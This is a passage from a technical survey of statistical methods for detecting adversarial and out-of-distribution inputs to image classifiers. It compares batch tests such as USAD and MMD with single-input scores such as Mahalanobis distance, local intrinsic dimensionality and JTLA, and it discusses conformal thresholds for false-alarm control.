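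Zhou and colleagues checked that VD and PCD respond to different things, using an artificial classifier with two inputs and one straight boundary. When they widened the spread of the queries but kept them equally far from the boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the queries towards the boundary without changing their spread, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD barely changed. Real attacks usually change both the spread and the distance at once.

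### Combining the two

USAD puts VD and PCD into a vector T = (VD, PCD)ᵀ and computes

T_USAD = Tᵀ S⁻¹ T,

where S is the covariance matrix of the two statistics on clean data. To estimate S, the defender repeatedly draws two separate groups from the clean pool and computes VD and PCD for each pair. If the statistics are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to VD²/s₁² + PCD²/s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations on clean data. This puts them on a common scale. If they tend to rise together on clean data, S⁻¹ gives less weight to a joint rise, since the second statistic then adds little to the first.

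A permutation test then sets the threshold, with S fixed across the shuffles. This procedure requires no adversarial examples, so a defender can use every query for testing.

### Results with small batches

The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for PGD images with perturbations limited to 4/255, at a 5 percent false-alarm level. Every query was adversarial, and the activations came from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18.

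| Test | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| MMDAgg | 34% | 48% | 63% | 91% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The multi-kernel tests MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL combine MMD values from several kernels, so their results depend less on the choice of any one kernel. MMD-FUSE takes a smooth version of the maximum, while MMD-DUAL weights the values by their correlations, as USAD does with VD and PCD. MMD-DUAL's 75 percent with ten queries shows how much combining kernels can help. Zhou and colleagues limited each test to two kernels, to match the two statistics in USAD, and the tests might have done better with more.

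VD alone detects every batch of ten, so this table is evidence for measuring spread and not for combining VD with PCD. The evidence for combining them comes from other networks. On WideResNet-28, a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, VD detected only 32 percent of PGD batches at the same budget, even with 50 queries. PCD detected 94 percent and USAD 96 percent, compared with 88 percent for MMD-DUAL. The perfect score with ten queries seems to depend partly on the use of ResNet-18.

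The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report that SAMMD detects 50 PGD queries 83 percent of the time in one experiment and 56 percent in another, with the same network, dataset and budget. The stated margins of error, about one or two percentage points, must leave out some important source of variation. A gap of ten or twenty points between two tests could easily come from the set-up, but the gap between 29 and 100 percent is probably real. Zhou and colleagues' PGD attack also took only five steps, compared with 20 in the SAMMD experiments.

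The results on ImageNet are similar. With 50 queries and a budget of 4/255 against ResNet-50, SAMMD detected 45 percent of PGD batches, VD 92 percent, PCD 94 percent and USAD 99 percent. For FGSM, VD detected 52 percent, PCD 93 percent and USAD 97 percent. All the ImageNet batches came from the same 500 attacked photographs, so the thousand repetitions behind each percentage reuse images many times.

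Zhou and colleagues also tested ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. PCD and USAD detected every batch from all five attacks, at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255. VD was again weaker against FGSM, detecting 77 percent of batches at 4/255 and 64 percent at 8/255. SAMMD, the weakest test in most comparisons, detected all of these batches. Spread is a good clue for many attacks, but evidently not for all.

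MMD sometimes detects shifts that VD misses, but adding it to USAD reduced detection of the weakest PGD attacks when Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 queries. The detection rate fell from 77 to 61 percent at a perturbation size of 1/255, and from 78 to 70 percent at 2/255. From 3/255 upwards, both versions detected every batch. An extra statistic adds random variation, which raises the threshold, so it improves detection only if it adds enough evidence to offset the higher threshold. Without MMD, however, USAD would miss an attack that moved all the activations by the same amount without changing their spread or their response to noise.

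Running 200 noisy copies of every input through the network takes time. On ImageNet, a USAD test with 50 queries took 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.10 for SAMMD and 0.015 for VD alone. On CIFAR-10, using 100 copies instead of 200 cut the total running time by about 40 percent without lowering PCD's detection rate. With 50 copies, however, the detection rate fell from 50 to 35 percent.

### Counting confident predictions

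All of these tests compare the queries with the reference set every time they run. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) avoids this by reducing the reference set to a few numbers in advance. Its method uses the classifier's output probabilities and an idea from selective prediction, in which a classifier makes no prediction when its confidence is low. Coverage is the fraction of inputs for which the classifier does make a prediction.

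The method measures confidence as 1 minus the entropy of the output probabilities, where entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. From the reference set, it finds ten confidence thresholds θ₁, …, θ₁₀, with target coverages spaced between 10 percent and just under 100 percent. For each threshold it also computes a lower bound bⱼ on the coverage to expect from clean inputs. When a window of k queries arrives, the detector computes the actual coverage ĉⱼ at each threshold and averages the shortfalls:

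V = (1/10) Σⱼ max(0, bⱼ − ĉⱼ).

A large V means the classifier is less confident than it should be on clean data. Testing at several thresholds matters because a shift may not affect all of them. With 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs chosen to be out-of-distribution, the bound held at 90 percent coverage, and the largest shortfall was near 40 percent.

Once the thresholds and bounds are set, the time for each test in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' method depends only on k. MMD's running time grows with the square of the number of reference inputs. The univariate Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the two samples one output or activation at a time, has to sort the reference values. In a simulation with a million reference inputs and a window of ten, Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds for their method and 95 seconds for KS, about 200,000 times as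 long. A defender could shorten the KS test by sorting the reference values once, but would still have to store them all.

They tested windows of 10 to 1,000 images on ImageNet, with a mixture of shifts that included FGSM, PGD, random noise, rotation and zoom. With ResNet-50, the AUROC over all these shifts was 0.78 for windows of 10, 0.88 for 20 and 0.95 for 50. With a small vision transformer, it was above 0.86 for windows of 10, about 0.2 higher than with the other methods. These figures pool deliberate perturbations with ordinary image changes, so they are weak evidence of how well the method detects attacks in particular.

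This method has two problems as an attack detector. First, V counts only coverage below the bound, so it cannot rise when the classifier becomes more confident than usual, and the method would miss an attack that produces very confident mistakes. Second, the attacks in the experiments had budgets of at most 0.0005, about an eighth of 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Perturbations this small probably leave many images close to a boundary, where confidence is low.

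The other problem is the false-alarm rate. Bar-Shalom and colleagues expect V to be zero on clean data and check this with a t-test. But with 49,000 reference images, each bound is almost equal to the true coverage, so a small clean window will fall below it about half the time by chance. The t-test also treats ten overlapping yes-or-no results for each input as independent, which makes its p-values too small. The comparison between methods still holds because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A defender, however, would do better to set the threshold from the values of V on clean windows.

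### Detecting an attack and removing it

An alarm on a batch normally means holding back or discarding all of it, including any clean images. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (*DDAD*, 2025) try to repair the images instead. They use a kernel of the same form as SAMMD's, also applied to activations from the second-to-last layer, and tune it on clean and adversarial images by maximising J. The resulting statistic, MMD-OPT, has two uses.

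During training, it guides a denoiser, a second network that tries to remove the perturbation from an image. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to adversarial images, pass them through the denoiser g, and adjust g to minimise

MMD-OPT(clean images, denoised images) + 0.01 × classification loss.

The MMD term pushes the denoised images as a group towards the distribution of clean images, while the classification loss rewards recovering the right label for each one. The classification loss is needed because, as with the cats and dogs, a batch can match the clean distribution even if many images have the wrong labels.

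When the defence is in use, MMD-OPT compares each batch with clean validation images. If the value is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier; otherwise it goes through the denoiser first. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to choose fixed thresholds of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. A fixed threshold lacks the permutation test's guarantee about false alarms, but a false alarm does less harm here because it only causes clean images to be denoised unnecessarily.

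On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255, the defence classified 94.2 percent of clean images and 67.5 percent of attacked images correctly. The best competitor on attacked images, a classifier trained on adversarial examples, classified 87.5 and 63.4 percent correctly. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, the defence reached 78.6 and 53.9 percent, compared with 70.7 and 42.2 percent for the best competing method of removing perturbations. The attacks were designed against the whole defence and differed from the attack Zhang and colleagues used for training.

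The comparison favours their defence because MMD-OPT used batches of 100 images that were either entirely clean or entirely adversarial, while the competing methods handle each image separately. Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from knowing when not to denoise, which is much easier to judge from 100 images than from one. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images became stable only with batches of about 100, and suggest that an online service could hold queries until it has enough.

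They also offer a theoretical reason to expect that evading such a detector is costly. For a classifier with two classes, they prove that

error on attacked data ≤ error on clean data + d₁,

where d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. This assumes that the perturbation never changes an image's true label. An attacker who makes d₁ small therefore cannot do much damage.

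The detector, however, measures MMD, which can be small when d₁ is large. For example, Carlini and Wagner's attack images fooled the classifier, so d₁ must have been large, but MMD on pixels showed no significant difference. The theorem supports comparing distributions, but it doesn't show that keeping MMD-OPT low makes an attack less effective.

### Which layer to compare

SAMMD, USAD and MMD-OPT all use the second-to-last layer. Gao and colleagues chose it after measuring the MMD between clean and adversarial activations at five layers of ResNet-18. The MMD was larger in the last group of convolutional layers and the pooling layer after it than in earlier layers, and the pooling layer has fewer dimensions. This fits the idea that small perturbations grow as they pass through the network. However, a larger MMD does not always mean a higher detection rate, because the random variation also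 differs between layers. Comparing J or the detection rates would have been more convincing.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compare the second-to-last layer with the output probabilities more directly, using KS and MMD. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet with ResNet-50, pooled over all their types of shift.

| Window size | KS, output probabilities | KS, second-to-last layer | MMD, output probabilities | MMD, second-to-last layer |
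|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

For windows of ten images, both tests work better on the second-to-last layer than on the output probabilities. For large windows, KS on the output probabilities is clearly the best of the four combinations of test and layer. MMD on the second-to-last layer stops improving at around 50 images, while MMD on the output probabilities keeps improving but remains much worse than KS. The tests were not compared on equal terms, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues limited MMD's reference set to 1,000 images to save time, while KS used 49,000. The best layer therefore depends on the test and the amount of data. A defender who expects small batches has good reason to start with the second-to-last layer.

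Gao and colleagues tried MMD on two more elaborate kinds of features from earlier detectors: local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many dimensions the data fill around an input, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of a class relative to the spread of the data. Both tests flagged clean data far more than 5 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues think the features are too sensitive to any perturbation, but sensitivity alone should not cause false alarms when both samples are clean, since a permutation test controls the false alarm rate for any fixed features. More likely, something in the procedure treated the reference images and the queries differently.

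The activations can come from a different network than the one under attack. Zhou and colleagues attacked WideResNet-28 with the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, and ran PCD on batches of 50. PCD detected 61 percent of the batches with WideResNet-28's own activations and all of them with activations from ResNet-18. SAMMD's detection rate instead fell from 29 percent to 19 percent with the same switch. Gao and colleagues also found that SAMMD could work with activations from a different network. They attribute this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to affect others.

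## How can a single input be tested?

Every test so far needs a batch of queries. With only one input, averaging can't smooth out the differences between clean images, so a single score has to separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. The threshold again comes from clean images, which here amounts to computing a p-value from the new input's rank among their scores.

Four detection scores from 2017 to 2019 became standard baselines. They measure the density of clean data around the input, the input's distance from the class averages, the local dimension of the data, and how much random noise changes the class scores.

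### Density in the last hidden layer

Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that an attack pushes an image out of the region of its own class and towards the region of another class, but usually not into it. An altered cat that the classifier labels a dog should then have activations unlike those of real dogs. For an input x with predicted label t, their score is

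K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²),

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ with label t, and φ(x) stands for the activations in the last hidden layer. Each term is a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1/σ². A low value is suspicious. Apart from a constant factor, this is the average similarity between one query and the clean images of its predicted class. MMD contains the same kind of average, taken over the whole batch and all classes.

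The density score needs only clean images with labels, but it can fail if the adversarial image ends up very close to real images of the new class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second score. They ran each image through the network 50 times, each time with a random half of the units in some layers switched off (a technique called dropout), and measured how much the output probabilities varied. A logistic regression combining the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10 over all the attacks. This combined detector needs known attacks because the regression learns its weights from adversarial examples.

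On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that 92 percent of images altered with a Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower density score than their originals, as the theory predicts. But Carlini and Wagner soon found that 80 percent of their adversarial images had a higher score than the originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. A detector that flags low scores would then tend to flag the original before the altered copy.

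Part of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the changes. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that makes large changes to a small number of pixels, with an average L2 distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised the L2 distance, and their average was 0.169, about one-sixteenth as large. Their network was also more accurate.

The dropout score performed better. Carlini and Wagner found that it detected 95 percent of their adversarial CIFAR-10 images and 75 percent of their adversarial MNIST digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

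### Distance from the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the individual training images with a summary: a mean μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations vary around their class means. Their score is

M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

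which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean. This distance counts a deviation as large only if it is large for the direction in which it points.

Suppose a layer has just two activations. Within each class both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The mean is (0, 0) for cats and (5, 3) for dogs. For an input that differs from a class mean by (a, b), the squared distance is

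(a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36.

Image A has activations (1, 1) and image B has (1, −1). Both are an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the cat mean, but A's squared Mahalanobis distance is (1 + 1 − 1.6)/0.36 = 1.1, while B's is (1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36 = 10. Their squared Mahalanobis distances from the dog mean are 20 and 17.8, so "cat" is the closest class for both, and their scores are −1.1 and −10. Neither of B's activations is unusual by itself, but real cat images rarely have one high and the other low. If the activations are normally distributed, 57 percent of real cat images have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, and 0.7 percent have a larger one than B. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the cut-off for the squared distance is 6.0, so the detector flags B but not A.

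Lee and colleagues justify the normal distribution by noting that normally distributed classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax formula. This shows that the assumption is compatible with a softmax classifier, but so are other distributions. Their better evidence is that labelling images by the closest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax classifier.

The means and the covariance require only labelled clean images, but the plain score was not very good. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected 54.5 percent of SVHN house numbers at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues then made two additions:

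- Before scoring an image, they moved every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the image look more typical. This alone raised the detection rate to 92.3 percent.
- They computed a score at several layers and took a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression. This alone gave 91.5 percent.

Together the two reached 96.4 percent. However, the defender now needs examples of what the detector should catch in order to choose the size of the pixel change and the weights. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 OOD images for this, or adversarial images to detect attacks.

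Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same network, the full method had an AUROC of 0.958. The results table lists this figure as an AUROC, but the paper's introduction presents it as a detection rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which would be a much stronger result.

### Local dimension

The neighbourhoods of two points can be equally dense but arranged differently. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The normal point's neighbours lie roughly along a curve, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread in more directions.

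Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this difference. If a circle drawn around a point doubles in radius, the number of data points inside it doubles when the data lie along a line and quadruples when they fill a plane. The growth in the number of neighbours therefore indicates the dimension. From the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest clean inputs, Ma and colleagues estimate it as

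LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹.

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7. If the distances are 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 and 4, the estimate is 5.8, because most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood, as they would in a space of many dimensions. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the estimates were about 1.5 for a normal point and 4.4 for an adversarial one. They expect adversarial images to have a high LID because an attack can change every pixel independently. This moves the image slightly off the region of real data, to a place where its neighbours come from more than one class.

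"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" describes a detector that estimates an input's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, using a random set of 100 clean images as the reference. A logistic regression then classifies the input from these estimates. It is trained on clean images, images with random noise and adversarial images, so the defender needs examples of known attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.99 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.82 against FGSM.

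### Sensitivity of the class scores to noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to the input and measure which way the class scores move, much as Zhou and colleagues' covariance statistic later did for batches. Write f_y for the score of the predicted class y and f_z for the score of some other class z. Their difference, f_z − f_y, is the log-odds of z against y, and noise η changes it by

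g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

The detector averages g over many draws of noise, subtracts the mean μ of g for clean images with the same pair of classes, and divides by the standard deviation σ of g for those images. It flags the input if the result exceeds the threshold for at least one class z.

Suppose the classifier labels an image a dog, and adding noise raises the log-odds of "cat" by 1.5 on average. If the average rise for clean dog images is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised value is (1.5 − 0.2)/0.4 = 3.25, and the image is probably an altered image of a cat.

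The idea is that an attack's change works only for one exact arrangement of pixels, so noise partly undoes it. Roth and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 image altered by up to 8/255 is only about 7.5 percent as far from its original as from the nearest other image. Noise therefore moves it back towards its true class, though usually not far enough to restore the correct label. Closeness to a class boundary does not explain the effect, because the adversarial images they measured were slightly farther from the nearest boundary on average (an L2 distance of 0.37) than the clean ones (0.27).

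Roth and colleagues report detection rates together with false-alarm rates, which makes their results easier to use than most. Against PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, they found:

| Dataset and network | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
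| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the 7-layer network's detection rate dropped from 95.0 to 91.6 percent, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8 to 4.8 percent. The attack was therefore harder to detect than the drop in detection rate alone shows.

It is not entirely clear what data this method needs. The values of μ and σ come from clean images, and Roth and colleagues describe the test as "completely attack agnostic". But they later say they calibrated it on L∞-limited perturbations, and that calibrating on L2 perturbations would probably improve their results against the Carlini-Wagner attack. A defender could set the thresholds from clean images alone, but might not match the detection rates in the table.

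### Why training on one attack may not help with another

A detector trained on known attacks learns how those attacks change clean images, but another attack may change them differently. Lee and colleagues measured the effect with a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs, the first for a detector trained on the attack being tested and the second for a detector trained only on FGSM. BIM is the basic iterative method, and DeepFool searches for the shortest path to a class boundary.

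| Score | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| LID | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.94 |

With an AUROC of 0.16, the detector usually rated BIM images as more normal than clean ones. Ma and colleagues found an even more extreme case, in which the dropout score had an AUROC of 0.03 against a version of BIM that always takes 50 steps. Their convincing explanation is that FGSM images tend to make the network less certain than clean images do, so the detector learns to flag uncertainty, but 50 steps of BIM push an image so far past the class boundary that the network becomes more certain than usual. The score still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but the detector has learned the wrong direction, and reversing the sign would have given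 an AUROC of 0.97.

A detector's performance can also depend on which network the attacker used. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, found that LID was ineffective on adversarial examples made with a network other than the one under attack. This matters in practice because attackers without access to a model often prepare their images on a substitute.

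A detector can also fail when it is trained on the attack it faces. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack to train an earlier detector, which relied on the principal components of the activations. On CIFAR-10, its first stage caught only 56 percent of the adversarial images and flagged 40 percent of the clean ones.

In the table, density and confidence together scored 0.56 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, barely above chance, even after training on that attack. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding. Ma and colleagues, however, measured an AUROC of 0.91 for density alone against the same attack on CIFAR-10. Like Feinman and colleagues, they used a 12-layer network with an accuracy of about 83 to 85 percent, while Lee and colleagues used ResNets, as did Carlini and Wagner. The density score may therefore work only on some types of network, but this is a guess because nobody has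 varied the network while holding the attack settings fixed.

### Testing every layer

Most of these scores leave the defender to choose which layers to use and how to combine them. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, propose JTLA, a method that makes both choices without known attacks. Unlike the density score, JTLA also uses the fact that an adversarial image should look wrong for the class the model predicts but fairly normal for its true class.

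At each layer, JTLA finds the k clean images whose activations are closest to the input's and counts their labels. It then compares these counts with what is usual for a class. If kᵢ of the neighbours belong to class i, and the usual proportion is πᵢ, the statistic is

T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ/(k πᵢ)),

which is near zero when the counts are as expected and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the model labels an image a dog, and images with this label usually have 80 percent dogs, 15 percent cats and 5 percent other animals among their neighbours. If the image's ten nearest neighbours are three dogs and seven cats, T = 3 log(3/8) + 7 log(7/1.5) = 7.8. Eight dogs, one cat and one other animal would give 0.3. If real cat images usually have 80 percent cats and 15 percent dogs among their neighbours, the same image measured against that pattern has T = 1.1, so its neighbours are more typical of a cat than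 of a dog.

The full procedure is:

1. At each layer, compute T for the predicted class and for every class that could be the true one.
2. Convert each T into a p-value, the fraction of clean images of that class with a T at least as large.
3. Combine the p-values across layers into one value q for each class. One option is Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent.
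4. Compute the score log(q_true/q_pred), where q_pred is the combined value for the predicted class and q_true is the largest value among the other classes.
5. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold chosen from clean images.

If the image above has q_pred = 0.001 for "dog" and q_true = 0.3 for "cat", its score is log 300 = 5.7. A normal image of a dog, with 0.6 for "dog" and 0.001 for "cat", scores −6.4. Fisher's method assumes that activations in successive layers are independent, which they clearly are not, but this does less harm than it might because the final threshold comes from the scores of clean images.

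According to Raghuram and colleagues, an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack tends to look normal for both its predicted class and its true class, so its score is moderate. A low threshold would therefore flag many of these images, which are false alarms in a test for attacks, though some operators might want them flagged anyway.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, JTLA did better than five earlier methods in almost all comparisons. The Mahalanobis and log-odds scores did well in some and failed in others. LID did poorly in nearly all of them, despite its AUROC of 0.99 in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be partly because the perturbations in the PGD images were limited to only 1/255. Raghuram and colleagues summarise performance with average precision and the part of the AUROC that covers low false-alarm rates. Both are sensible when attacks are rare, but neither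 gives the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### When an OOD score catches an attack

An OOD score detects an attack only if the attack makes the input unusual by that score's measure, which depends heavily on when the attack stops. Ma and colleagues tested the density score on CIFAR-10 against two versions of BIM. The AUROC was 0.99 for the version that always takes 50 steps, which moves the activations far from those of real images, but only 0.68 for the version that stops as soon as the label changes.

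Adversarial images can have lower uncertainty scores than their originals. Feinman and colleagues found that only 4 percent of CIFAR-10 images from the long version of BIM had higher dropout uncertainty than their originals, compared with 83 percent for the version that stops early. An OOD detector that flags low confidence would miss nearly all the images from the long version.

Scores designed to detect attacks can miss OOD inputs. A photograph of a chair does not fit any class in a classifier for animals, so q_true and q_pred are both small in JTLA. If both are 0.001, the score is log 1 = 0, well below the altered cat's 5.7. For OOD inputs, Raghuram and colleagues use a different formula, −log q_pred, which measures only how unusual the input is for its predicted class. With this formula, JTLA did better than the other methods that train only on clean data, but worse than the Mahalanobis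 score, which was fitted using examples of OOD images.

The Mahalanobis detector's performance can depend heavily on the examples used to tune it. When Lee and colleagues tuned it on adversarial images made with FGSM instead of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, its detection rate for images of house numbers, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, fell from 96.4 to 75.8 percent with a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 91.9 to 41.9 percent with a classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In other cases the loss was tiny. For LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the rate with the CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 98.9 to 98.1 percent. The same formula can detect both adversarial and OOD inputs, but a defender who wants to catch both should tune and test it on both.

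### Recent detectors

Detectors that learn from known attacks have become better at generalising. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025, train a detector on artificial perturbations that they vary continually, so that it does not settle on the quirks of one attack. The procedure is:

1. Attack the training images with a common method such as FGSM, and subtract the originals to obtain the perturbations.
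2. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to these perturbations.
3. For each batch of training data, randomly shift the mean and covariance of this distribution and draw new perturbations from it.
4. Keep the perturbations only in certain places, chosen for fine detail and for their importance in the image, and set them to zero elsewhere.
5. Add the results to half of the clean images in the batch, and train a second network to tell the two halves apart.

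Step 4 deals with attacks that use generative models. These attacks concentrate their changes in detailed and prominent parts of an image, while PGD spreads its changes more evenly. Wang and colleagues say that such attacks evade earlier detectors, but that their detector catches them, along with physical attacks such as printed patches. Their detector works on the image and does not need the activations of the classifier it protects.

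They tested several detectors on ImageNet against MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum that was not used to train the detectors. Their method had an AUROC of 0.993 and took 4.9 seconds to check 100 images. EPSAD, which uses a diffusion model, reached 0.992 but took 397 seconds, so the gain over it is almost entirely in speed. LID took 1.8 seconds and reached 0.915. MI-FGSM is closely related to FGSM, so if the training started from FGSM, this was a fairly mild test of generalisation.

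Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.993 could detect anywhere from 31 percent to nearly 100 percent of adversarial examples at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect generalisation, but it is weak, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. They define two noise distributions as "proximal" if the distance between them is below some positive number, which is true of any two distributions a finite distance apart. Their theorem then assumes that the means and spreads of the distributions are already close.

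In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) build a detector that needs no examples of attacks or OOD images. They train a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that gradually turns random noise into an image and can also run backwards. When the model runs backwards, a clean CIFAR-10 image should become 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and an unusual image should not. A single image therefore gives the detector thousands of numbers to test, which provides some of the advantages of a batch.

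The method, SITN, computes two statistics from these numbers. The first, the Anderson-Darling statistic, measures how far their distribution is from the normal curve. The second tests for dependence using the power spectrum, which gives the strength of repeating patterns at each frequency. SITN divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean, and this ratio is about 1 for independent normal noise and higher when there are regular patterns. SITN then ranks each statistic against its values for clean images and uses the more extreme rank as the score.

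With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, SITN's AUROC was 0.95 for SVHN house numbers and 0.67 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Using the flow's likelihood for an image works much worse. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.11, because the flow assigned them higher likelihoods than real CIFAR-10 images. On 19 kinds of image corruption, SITN's AUROC averaged 0.85, with 0.97 for JPEG compression and 0.60 for changes in contrast. SITN also tends to flag clean images with large areas of plain background, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise.

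Bomatter and colleagues prove an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but the limit is loose. With their 5,000 calibration images and a target rate of 5 percent, the limit is about 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In their experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the target.

The experiments on SITN did not include adversarial examples. Its results on JPEG compression suggest that it can detect fine changes in pixels, but a corruption is not designed to fool a particular classifier, and it may change an image far more than an attack limited to 8/255.

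## How does the size of the reference set affect false alarms?

Every single-input detector compares a score with a threshold. If the threshold is set from too few clean images, it can easily be too high or too low, and the false-alarm rate will be wrong for as long as the defender uses those images. A thousand images are enough to keep this error modest at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but not at 0.1 percent.

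### The conformal p-value

Suppose the detector gives higher scores to more suspicious inputs, and the calibration set has n clean images with scores S₁, …, Sₙ. For a new input with score S, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ S)/(n + 1).

The detector flags the input if p ≤ α. With 99 calibration images, three of which score at least as high as the new input, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. This is a permutation test with a batch of one, and it controls false alarms for the same reason. The detector scores the new input and the n calibration images with the same fixed formula, so if the new input is clean and exchangeable with them, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Without ties, p ≤ α for ℓ of these ranks, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The probability of a false alarm is therefore ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α, and ties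 can only lower it.

As in other permutation tests, leaving out the "+ 1" causes extra false alarms. With 100 images and α at 5 percent, the average false alarm rate would be 6/101, or 5.9 percent. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measured a similar effect on missed detections, using a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of unsupported citations. With 25 calibration examples, the uncorrected threshold caught 84.8 percent and the corrected one 92.2 percent. With 200 examples, the two differed by half a percentage point.

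### The average rate and the rate you actually get

This guarantee averages over both the new input and the choice of calibration set. If many defenders each collected their own calibration set, their false-alarm rates would average at most α. But a defender normally has one calibration set and uses it for months. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that buys one expensive clean dataset and builds a detector on it. The company can learn little from the average guarantee about how often its own detector will raise false alarms.

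Fortunately, the spread around the average is known exactly. Replace each calibration score with the fraction of all clean inputs that would score higher. If the scores are continuous and the images are independent draws, these fractions are n independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds the ℓ-th highest calibration score, so its true false-alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of the n random numbers. That quantity has a well-known distribution:

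true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

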